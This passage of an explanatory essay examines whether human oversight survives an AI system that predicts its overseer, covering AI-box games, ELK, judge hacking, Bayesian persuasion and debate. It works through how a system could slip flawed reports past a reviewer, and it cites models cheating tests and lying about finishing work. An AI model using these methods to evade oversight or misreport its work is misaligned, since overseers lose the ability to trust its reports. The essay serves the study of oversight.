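# Can humans oversee an AI system that predicts them better than they predict themselves?

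## What oversight is, and what it means to predict an overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge what an AI system produces or decide what it may do. An overseer is any person or body with that job, such as a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers, an engineer who reviews code, or a board that decides whether a company may release a new system. Oversight relies on the overseer's verdict depending on the quality of the work. That dependence is less reliable when a system can predict the verdict, because the system may be able to choose output that will be approved regardless of its quality.

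Suppose an engineer at a software company must approve or reject a report from an AI system. The system has examined a change to the company's payment software and concluded that the change is safe to deploy. It can word that conclusion in many ways and predict how likely she is to approve each version, but she sees only one.

### What overseers do

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a preprint of May 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgment at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want: choosing the training data, learning from people's preferences, auditing the system, and watching it while it works. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) also write, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

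The effect of an overseer's mistake depends on the job. Overseers who rate outputs during training change the system itself, so a consistent error in their ratings can shape how it behaves. Overseers who review finished work, like the engineer, may let one bad report through. Others grant permissions, such as access to a customer database, and a mistake there expands what the system can do next. Someone also has to decide when to stop a system. Automated filters do a growing part of this work, but AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, predicts that a person will eventually need to confirm any consequential action that follows from such a filter.

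Human raters can still catch some of an AI model's mistakes, even when the model is right slightly more often than they are. Shi and colleagues gave 3,957 questions about safety issues, such as deception and unsafe actions, to a model and to groups of three paid raters. The model was right 65.3% of the time, and the raters' most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, however, the raters were right and the model was wrong, so a company that let the model check its own work would lose all of those corrections.

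Ratings enter training mostly through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and say which they prefer. Developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the main system until its outputs score well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses the same process but takes the reward from a language model acting as judge. The reward model in the first method is a predictor of human raters that developers build on purpose. It is harder to see what the main system learns about its raters during training. Here, a "model of the overseer" means whatever in a system lets it predict how an overseer will respond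 to a given output. It need not be a separate component or have been put there deliberately.

### Three kinds of prediction

"The system can predict her" might mean any of three things, and they call for different information:

- P(approve | report): the chance that a typical engineer approves a given report. Records of many reviewers are enough to estimate it.
- P(approve | report, this engineer): the chance that she in particular approves it. This takes her past reviews, or something else about her.
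- P(next reply | report, this engineer, conversation so far): what she will write back, given that she has just asked about the failed test on page four.

Success at one of these kinds of prediction does not guarantee success at the others. A system may correctly predict that 70 in 100 engineers would approve a report, yet be unable to predict whether a particular engineer would. It may have learned her reviewing habits from two hundred earlier cases and still fail to predict her next message, because a colleague has just told her about an outage. Conversation is easier to predict in one respect, because the system can predict one step at a time and use each of her answers to make the next prediction.

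Meta's Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, is an example of a system that predicts particular people. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, attribute part of its success to its ability to predict the other players' intentions and fit its messages to them. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that they had played a machine. Diplomacy, unlike an engineer's working day, has fixed rules and a small set of moves.

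What, then, does it mean for a system to predict people better than they predict themselves? It means that its forecasts of their behaviour are more accurate than their own forecasts of the same behaviour. A small invented case shows how one would check. The engineer is about to review ten reports that lack a plan for undoing the change if it goes wrong. She believes she insists on such plans, so she puts her chance of approving each report at 10%. The system puts it at 40%. She approves four. One standard way to score such forecasts is to take the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and average it over the cases, so that lower is better:

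- her score: (4 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.33
- the system's score: (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24

The system predicts her better than she predicts herself, but beating a person's self-forecast can be very easy. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the system in this case could not have identified which four reports she would pass. The ability that would endanger her is also slightly different. To choose between two wordings, a system needs to predict which one she is more likely to approve, and it can get that right even when its probabilities are poor and her self-knowledge is excellent.

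People can be wrong about what they want as well as about what they will do. The alignment researchers Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, replying to comments on their work, grant that people can misjudge their own values and what those values imply for a decision, for example under time pressure. But they still maintain that something is a human value only if people hold it, so a human has to confirm that an AI system's action is acceptable. On that view, even a perfect prediction of the engineer's approval could not replace her approval, and a company that skipped her review because it already knew the answer would lack that confirmation.

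### Persuasion, manipulation and error

Persuasion is changing a belief or a choice by communication. Burtell and Woodside note that the word usually implies intent, but they drop that condition for AI systems, because a system may change its users' beliefs even when its designers did not intend it and no such purpose can be confidently attributed to the system itself. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it. If the system predicts that the engineer will ask about the failed test and puts a full explanation on the first page, it has persuaded her. It has manipulated her if it predicts that she reads carelessly after five o'clock and delivers the report at ten past. The system can use the same model of the overseer for both, which is one reason why showing that it predicts people well does not by itself settle whether it is dangerous.

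A system counts as adversarial if its outputs are selected to produce a result that the overseer would reject if fully informed. This definition doesn't require intent, so training that rewards a system for winning approval could make it adversarial even if no person or AI intends to work against the overseer.

Whether prediction pays depends a good deal on what kind of mistakes she makes. Write a rating as

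r = q + b + e

where q is the true quality of the work, b is an error that recurs on a given kind of case, and e is an error that varies by chance from one judgment to the next. If she passes a bad report because her phone rang, that is random error, e. If she reliably passes reports that open with a long list of successful tests, relevant or not, that is systematic error, b. Averaging many independent ratings shrinks e towards zero and leaves b where it was.

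When reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts, adding more of them can make the result worse. Suppose each of three engineers independently has a 70% chance of wrongly approving reports of this sort. A majority will wrongly approve about 78% of the time. If each engineer's chance were 30%, the majority would be wrong only about 22% of the time. Training the reviewers may not fix this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges show hindsight bias and anchoring, in which an early figure pulls later estimates towards it.

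An AI system can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, but not its random ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking", taken from Voudouris, Witte and Akata, for AI systems exploiting a judge's biases and prior beliefs. More generally, it means winning a judge's approval by exploiting systematic errors instead of being right. Kenton and colleagues observed it in an experiment with mathematics problems, in which they rewarded a model according to the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. They polled the judge eight times on each answer and averaged the votes, which removed some of the random error, e, but none of the bias, b. When no opponent criticised the answers, the model's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

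The judge there was a language model, and its answers could be checked against a key. The engineer is worse off in one respect, because her report has no answer key and nobody can check whether her approvals are diverging from the truth. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks like this one.

### Where human supervision runs short

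In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. All five could arise when the engineer supervises an AI.

One is "biased and context-sensitive judgement". The same group's workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), gives the example of an irrelevant extra option that shifts people's preference between two others. A mediocre report may look sound to the engineer because a terrible one came just before it.

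Another is "plural and contested values". Values differ between people and cultures and change over time, so a colleague in the security team might weigh speed against risk differently from her without either being mistaken. Collecting ratings more carefully would not produce a single correct answer.

"Limited attention and throughput" is the most mundane of the five and perhaps the easiest to exploit. A person can take in only so much text or so many claims in a given time, while an AI system can increase how much it delivers almost at will. AISI adds that auditors find it hard to stay alert for a rare harmful case when nearly all the cases they see are harmless.

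Another limitation is "limited counterfactual reasoning", or difficulty working out what would have happened if things had been different. The engineer has the report the system sent but not the versions it could have sent instead, and she would have to imagine those to judge whether this one is candid.

The last, "expertise-limited verification", occurs when the reviewer doesn't know enough to check the work. AISI's example is code written for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

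All five exist without any prediction, and even an entirely honest system would run into them. A system with a model of its overseer can also target them, because it can predict which bias this engineer has, how many pages she reads before she skims, and which technical claims she will take on trust. Disagreement about values seems to me only a partial exception, since a system could still learn whose values the reviewer holds and write to suit those.

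Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually with help from other AI systems. AISI describes the idea as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Debate rests on the assumption that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). In consultancy, one AI system argues one side to the judge unopposed. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes.

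These methods still end with a judge, whose habits affect the result. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by AISI researchers, calls systematic human error a weak point for debate and notes that the research agenda of the AI developer Anthropic does the same.

The engineer's company could also use simpler measures. It could add friction, meaning deliberate limits on the speed, length or ease of an exchange or decision, such as a two-page cap on reports or a night's wait before approval. It could add an institutional check, meaning a rule or division of roles that makes the outcome depend on more than one person's judgment, such as a required second signature from the security team. But a system that can predict the engineer might also predict the effects of the cap and the wait, and what the second signatory will decide. People who have thought about this problem draw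 four different conclusions.

One answer is that human oversight then fails, because the system can predict every check people devise and tailor its output to get past it. Another is that a rival AI system can keep the judge from being misled by exposing what the first one hides or distorts. Others doubt the premise, arguing that people are too hard to predict and steer for a system to gain that much control by modeling its overseer. Still others hold that certain safeguards work even against a system that foresees every human response, because they don't depend on surprising it.

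## The case that human oversight fails against a better predictor

The most pessimistic answer rests on a short argument with four premises:

1. Oversight maps outputs to responses. For every report the system could send, there is a response the engineer would give.
2. The system can predict that map, at least well enough to tell which of two reports she is more likely to approve.
3. The system picks what to send by the response it predicts.
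4. A countermeasure, such as a two-page cap or a second signature, is just a new map, and the system can predict that one as well.

If all four hold, the company learns little from her approval about whether the payment change is safe, because the system would have found a report she would approve either way. A stricter review would not help, because the system would predict her response to that too.

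The conclusion also assumes that she would approve at least one possible bad report. A reviewer who approved only sound reports could be completely predictable and still safe, because the system could get her approval only by sending a sound report. There is surely some bad report that one tired engineer would approve, but it is less obvious that any would get past a whole company with test machines, logs and a month to decide.

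### Where the argument came from

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought developers could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until the developers were convinced it was safe. He replied that "humans are not secure", and that a mind faster and better than ours could probably take over a person's mind through a text terminal. When some people said nothing could persuade them, he offered them a game. He would play the AI, they would play a gatekeeper, and the two would talk privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper refused to release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay them.

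His page on these AI-box experiments lists two games, one in March 2002 with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper and $10 at stake, and one in July with David McFadzean as gatekeeper and $20 at stake. The Spectator reports that at least two gatekeepers chose to open the box.

Yudkowsky won't say how he persuaded his gatekeepers, and his rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. He argues that outsiders who read the winning argument would tell themselves it would never have worked on them. That is a fair point about hindsight, but the secrecy means nobody else can check whether he won by predicting his gatekeepers, by wearing them down, or by convincing them that losing would make other people take the danger seriously. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

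Each side won some of the later games. Knowledge (XXG)'s *AI capability control* includes an account, apparently Yudkowsky's own, of three more games, of which he won the first and lost the next two. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Losers on each side have also published first-hand accounts: *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. In the second, the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. Players choose whether to publish, so these reports can't establish a success rate. They do show that a person with no superhuman abilities can sometimes talk another person out of a firm resolution.

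The rules of these games matter more than the results. The gatekeeper has sole power over the decision and may not talk to friends or require the AI to face a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests a cancer cure that the AI has offered, the AI player decides what the test finds. These restrictions suit Yudkowsky's narrow claim, which is about one mind and one text channel, but they rule out most of the precautions an organisation would take against a persuasive AI. The games therefore provide no evidence on whether an AI could also get past those precautions. A commenter on the frustrated player's post pointed out that, with a real AI, the natural reply to a tempting offer would be to sleep on it and ask some other smart people. Yudkowsky suggested versions with several gatekeepers and left them for others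 to run.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a larger-scale version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a far higher bar than predicting one engineer better than they predict themselves.

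Bostrom then considers how developers might limit what such a system can do. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, describes several methods, and a good predictor would strain at least three of them:

- Boxing restricts the system's contact with the world, but somebody still has to read what comes out. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) paraphrases Bostrom as saying that human beings are not secure systems, especially against a superintelligent schemer.
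- Stunting limits the system's abilities or information. A strong system may infer a great deal from the little it gets.
- Tripwires are tests that the system doesn't know about, which shut it down if it crosses a line. They depend on its not guessing where they are.

According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' account of his argument, Bostrom thought developers would have to put such measures in place before a system became superintelligent, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that more intelligence need not bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer beside a human to a human beside a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if an elephant beside a mouse were the better comparison. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to the option of cutting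 off the electricity.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the strongest version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's thesis as the claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The Spectator connects the book to the old game, since a new superintelligence would probably need people's cooperation at first and might have to manipulate them to get it. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose", calls trying to counter or contain such systems "a dicey affair". The chapter also covers open conflict and new technology, so the book's case would survive even if manipulation turned out to be hard. A critical review in Lawfare says the book leaves some questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in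 overthrowing humanity.

The argument so far concerns minds far beyond ours. It is more troubling if a mediocre predictor is enough to make oversight fail, and simple arithmetic suggests that it can be.

### Three hundred drafts

Suppose the engineer is excellent and wrongly passes only 1% of flawed reports. A system that sends her a flawed report at random will succeed one time in a hundred. Now let it write 300 flawed drafts before it sends anything. About 3 of them would pass. It doesn't know which ones, but its model of the overseer marks 80% of the drafts that would pass and 1% of the drafts that would not:

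- drafts that would pass and get a mark: 3 × 0.80 = 2.4
- drafts that would fail and get a mark: 297 × 0.01 = 2.97
- chance that a marked draft passes: 2.4 / (2.4 + 2.97) ≈ 0.45

So the system marks about 5.4 drafts and sends one of them, which gets past the engineer about 45% of the time. She is as careful as before, and if her manager audited her on ordinary flawed reports, she would still catch 99% of them.

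This predictor isn't especially impressive, since more than half of its marks are wrong. Its value comes mainly from how seldom it marks a draft that would fail:

| Failing drafts marked by mistake | Chance that a marked draft passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 89% |

Even the worst predictor in the table multiplies the system's chances by seven.

The calculation's most important assumption is that her mistakes are systematic. If they were random, every flawed draft would be equally likely to pass, and the success rate would stay at 1% however accurate the predictor was. If they were partly systematic and partly random, the rate would fall in between. Suppose that 0.5% of flawed drafts would always pass and that each of the others has a 0.5% chance of passing by luck. Her overall error rate is still 1%, but the same predictor succeeds about 29% of the time.

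The drafts must also differ in ways that matter to her, because 300 rewordings of the same paragraph may all fail together. Even if the drafts are fully independent, there is a 5% chance that none of the 300 would pass. The predictor must be as accurate on these drafts as it was on the past reports it learned from. Drafting must take little effort, and the other 299 drafts must go unread.

Finally, the example covers only one attempt and leaves out what happens if it fails. With a 45% chance of success, there is a 55% chance that the engineer finds a serious flaw in a report written to get past her. A few such failures could end the system's attempts if the company responds by investigating it. But if the company only asks for a corrected report, the system can try again with one more data point about her.

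### Training that rewards what people would believe

The example doesn't explain why a system would choose reports in this way. Training can produce this behaviour without any intent, and a proposal for making AI systems honest gives one of the clearest accounts of how this happens.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose forecast people like. But some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture still looks fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast that picture correctly. To get at this information, the developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in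 the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in that training. One, called the direct translator, converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The other, called the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the forecast video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

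The translator and the simulator give identical answers on the simple cases, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. When there is a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The simulator is a model of the overseer, and the developers would have trained it while trying to get honest answers.

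The proposed repairs to the training seem to illustrate the argument's fourth premise. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. This works against a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not against one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could have thought of. In another, AI assistants teach the labellers more about the world. A reporter could then imitate these better-informed people and would still be wrong about tampering that relies on physics they don't understand.

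The Alignment Research Center, which published the original proposal, later reported more strategies and counterexamples in *ELK prize results*. One strategy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit what a person can see.

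The repairs are all limited by their labels, which come from human judgement, however well informed. If developers had cases that fool people, and knew the truth about them from another source, the translator would score higher than the simulator on those cases. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to build such a dataset and concluded that none of their proposals works in the worst case.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a training method once it can describe one plausible way for the method to fail, and it states that it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. The paper shows that training can reward a system for reporting what people would believe, but not that training usually does so. It also expresses optimism about finding a solution.

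### Errors that collect where reviewers don't look

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at AISI, does not even assume that the AI has an internal model of a human observer. It considers AI agents that carry out safety research and learn from human feedback, and it assumes that they are not scheming, meaning that they do not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Training pushes the agents away from mistakes that reviewers can recognise but rewards the ones they can't, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

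An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Of 100 flawed reports, 50 contain an obvious kind of error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 contain a subtle kind, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch 50 reports and approve the other 50, of which 5 have obvious errors and 45 have subtle ones. If training then shifts the system's errors to match the mix in the approved reports, its next 100 flawed reports will include 10 with obvious errors and 90 with subtle ones, and the same reviewers will catch only 18. The system ends up making errors that the reviewers tend to miss without having to predict the reviewers, because their own approvals selected for those errors.

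The example fixes the number of flawed reports at 100, but real training may well reduce it, since sound work also wins approval. A company could then have fewer errors overall, with the remaining ones much harder to detect.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why oversight might fail. AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it. And because agents share training data and methods, ten of their papers that seem to support each other may all be wrong for the same reason.

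The paper argues this but does not measure it. It cites evidence that current models make errors of a worrying type. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But the paper grants that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and these figures don't show errors shifting towards the kinds that reviewers miss. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because reward rose while accuracy fell, but the judge being exploited was an AI model.

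The argument also depends on mistakes not being caught and corrected later. In most fields, later experiments and real use expose mistakes that reviewers missed. For example, an unsafe change to payment software will probably show up as failed payments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about decisions that don't allow this kind of correction, such as releasing a dangerous AI system after a mistaken safety assessment. A company relies more on the reviewer being right the first time when it learns less from its failures or is less able to tolerate them.

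### A judge who makes no mistakes

Every way of getting past the overseer described so far depends on her making errors. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can steer even a receiver who makes no errors.

In their example a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both start out believing that there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence she always acquits, and with an investigation that always reveals the truth she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets to design the investigation, and he can do better than either. His best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. For every 100 defendants:

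- 30 are guilty, and all 30 get the result "guilty"
- 70 are innocent, of whom 30 get "guilty" and 40 get "innocent"

A "guilty" result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100. Nobody has lied to her, she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she updates her beliefs perfectly. But Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%), and the prosecutor controls how they spread around that average.

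The judge gives the correct verdict 70 times in 100 with the investigation the prosecutor designed, the same as she would with no investigation. A fully revealing investigation would have made her right every time.

An AI system that designs the tests for its own code has a similar opportunity. Suppose that 30% of its changes are safe, and that its tests pass every safe change and three in seven of the unsafe ones. An engineer who approves any change with at least a 50% chance of being safe would approve every change that passes, which is 60% of the total, even knowing exactly how the tests work. The economist Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, connected this model to persuasive AI in general.

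The result depends on a demanding condition, which is that the prosecutor commits to the investigation in advance and reports whatever it finds. If he could choose what to announce afterwards, he would announce "guilty" every time, and the judge, knowing this, would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of real commitments, including a prosecutor's legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused and the public registration of clinical trials. They also prove that no other form of communication gains the sender more, so 60% is the most that a prosecutor could get from this judge. The system with 300 drafts has made no such commitment. A rational engineer who knew about the other 299 would discount the report, so the trick works best on someone who doesn't know about them.

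The prosecutor also has to know his judge precisely. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge, who suffers more from convicting an innocent person than she gains from a correct verdict. If that loss is twice the size of the gain, she needs to be 75% sure before she convicts, and even the prosecutor's best investigation yields only 40 convictions in 100. A prosecutor who mistook her for the original judge would get no convictions, because his "guilty" results would leave her only 50% sure. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal 2025) studies a related problem, in which the judge knows the prior probability of guilt but the prosecutor does not.

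A good model of the overseer is therefore useful even if she has no weaknesses, because it shows how little evidence will satisfy her. Persuasion that relies on so little evidence is also fragile. The original judge is exactly undecided when she convicts, so a little information from any other source could change her verdict.

### Is every countermeasure a predictable human response?

The weakest of the four premises is the last, that a countermeasure is just another human response, which the system can predict and therefore defeat. One problem is that some countermeasures aren't human responses. For example, a company can adopt rules that ignore the system's words.

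If the countermeasure is a human response, the system may need time to learn to predict it. The system may have learned the engineer's habits from two hundred past reviews, but none with a two-page cap and a colleague checking her work, so its accuracy could drop at first. In the selection example, if the share of failing drafts that it marks by mistake rose from 1% to 10%, its chance of success would fall from 45% to 7%. Its accuracy could recover as it collected new reviews, so this is a reason to expect delay more than lasting protection.

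A deeper problem with this argument is that the system may predict a countermeasure perfectly and still be unable to get past it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention such a case in a footnote. Suppose the judge can also make commitments, and announces that she will acquit unless the investigation leaves her certain of guilt. The prosecutor can now predict her response to any evidence, but this doesn't help him, because anything short of the full truth gets him an acquittal. His best choice is the fully revealing investigation, which leads to 30 convictions in 100, all of them correct. The judge wants him to predict her here, since he will reveal everything only if he believes she will keep her commitment.

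The pessimist can reasonably reply that the judge may not follow through. If the evidence left her 90% sure of guilt, an acquittal would probably be a mistake, and she would be tempted to make an exception. A prosecutor who foresaw the exception would go back to designing evidence around it. The AI-box game has the same difficulty. The commenter who wanted to sleep on the AI's offers also suggested that a gatekeeper could win by deciding beforehand to answer every offer with the same refusal. A gatekeeper who did so would be entirely predictable, and impossible to beat. Yet Yudkowsky chose opponents who said they could not imagine being persuaded, and some of them still opened the box.

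A system that predicts people well might not need to find a flaw in a rule if it can find someone willing to waive it. How much protection the rule gives then depends on who can grant exceptions and whether the system can talk to them.

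## The case that opposing AI systems can keep a human judge on the truth

In the pessimist's argument, the engineer faces an AI system that can predict her, and nobody on her side can do the same. Debate adds a second AI system that predicts her equally well and gains whenever the first one loses, without requiring her to become less predictable.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both systems on the verdicts. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

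Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and would sometimes have been wrong. The debate therefore ends only when one side doesn't expect another statement to change her mind, which means the design already relies on the debaters' ability to predict her. The debate also follows a single line of argument. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

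This narrowing lets a weak judge settle very large questions. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. She must also state a count for each half of the range. At least one count must be wrong, and Bob points out which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and check whether that number is prime.

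*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how code review could work the same way. Bob claims one function returns a wrong value, Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the company runs a different version. The engineer can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

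Irving and colleagues also proved what debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with a simple program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one AI system gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With a debate of many rounds, it can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory limited in the same way as the judge's running time. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a turn limit. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

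With human judges, debate between AI systems depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper presents this as a claim researchers must test in each setting, and later experiments have tried to do so.

### Why the judge can be predictable

To mislead the engineer, a system working alone needs to find a flawed report that she would approve. In a debate, Alice needs to find one that the engineer would still approve after hearing the best reply Bob can find. Bob's model of the engineer helps her, because Bob can use it to choose the objection she is most likely to understand.

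The earlier formula for a rating, r = q + b + e, shows which of her errors still matter. In a debate she compares two sides, so the result depends on the difference between them:

r(Alice) − r(Bob) = [q(Alice) − q(Bob)] + [b(Alice) − b(Bob)] + random error

If she is too impressed by long lists of tests, both debaters can supply one, and the two b terms cancel. But if she already believes the payment change is safe, her bias helps only the debater who argues that it is. So debate can work with a biased and fully predictable judge, as long as her biases don't favour the false side by more than the true side's advantage in quality.

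Human judges sometimes assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. Irving and colleagues begin their list of worries about AI debate with this tendency, called belief bias. They suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote of several, though a vote wouldn't remove a bias that the judges share.

Suppose Alice predicts the engineer perfectly and writes 300 flawed drafts, as in the last section, and 1% of flawed drafts would get past the engineer if nobody argued against them. Alice then has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Now suppose her opponent, Bob, has a convincing reply to nine in ten of the drafts that would have passed. Only one flawed draft in a thousand still works, and Alice's chance falls to 26%, but it goes back up to 95% if she writes 3,000 drafts. Bob has made her search ten times longer, which helps if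 drafting takes a lot of time or compute. To make her search fail however many drafts she writes, he would need a convincing reply to every flawed draft she could write.

A debater might also manipulate the judge so thoroughly that she ignores the other side. Irving and colleagues take Yudkowsky's warning about manipulation through text seriously, but they doubt that one short sentence could do this. If statements are short, the debater would need several, and the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. They admit that this would be little comfort if the first successful attempt let a dangerous system escape.

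### What economists have found about rival persuaders

Economists have studied the same question with a judge who makes no reasoning errors. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who designed the investigation got 60 of 100 defendants convicted, although only 30 were guilty. If the defendants have a lawyer who can also commission investigations, the lawyer can hold convictions to 30 by revealing the whole truth, and the prosecutor can secure 30 in the same way. Neither will accept a worse result, so exactly 30 defendants are convicted.

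Ravindran and Cui (2020) proved a much more general version in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*. When persuaders have directly opposed interests and can run independent investigations of any design, the judge typically learns the full truth in every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy. The result can fail if the persuaders have only a few kinds of investigation to choose from.

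Rivalry alone isn't enough. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, describe two drug companies whose products each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better one only if it is more than 50% likely to work well. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or stay silent, with these results:

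| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25% and 25% of patients | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so the patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to raise their joint sales, both would disclose their results. But if each could also test the other's drug, each would gain by exposing its rival, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

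Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to give people at least as much information as collusion if, and only if, each persuader could reveal as much alone as all of them could together. For the engineer's company, this is a reason to give Bob access to Alice's code, test results and logs. An opponent that could only submit its own report would be in the same position as the drug companies.

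Their model also assumes that the receiver can process every message without effort, so no persuader can drown out the others with useless ones. An engineer who starts skimming after ten pages doesn't fit this assumption. Debate partly compensates by limiting length and focusing on one disputed step.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The 2018 proof assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the false step. Real systems can't always find it, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. In an obfuscated argument, Alice breaks a false claim into parts so that both sides know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can locate it.

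For example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob would have to find a factor to know which of these claims to challenge. He can't, so he loses a debate about a question that both sides could answer correctly. Alice doesn't need to predict the judge to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

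Their remedy is prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts.
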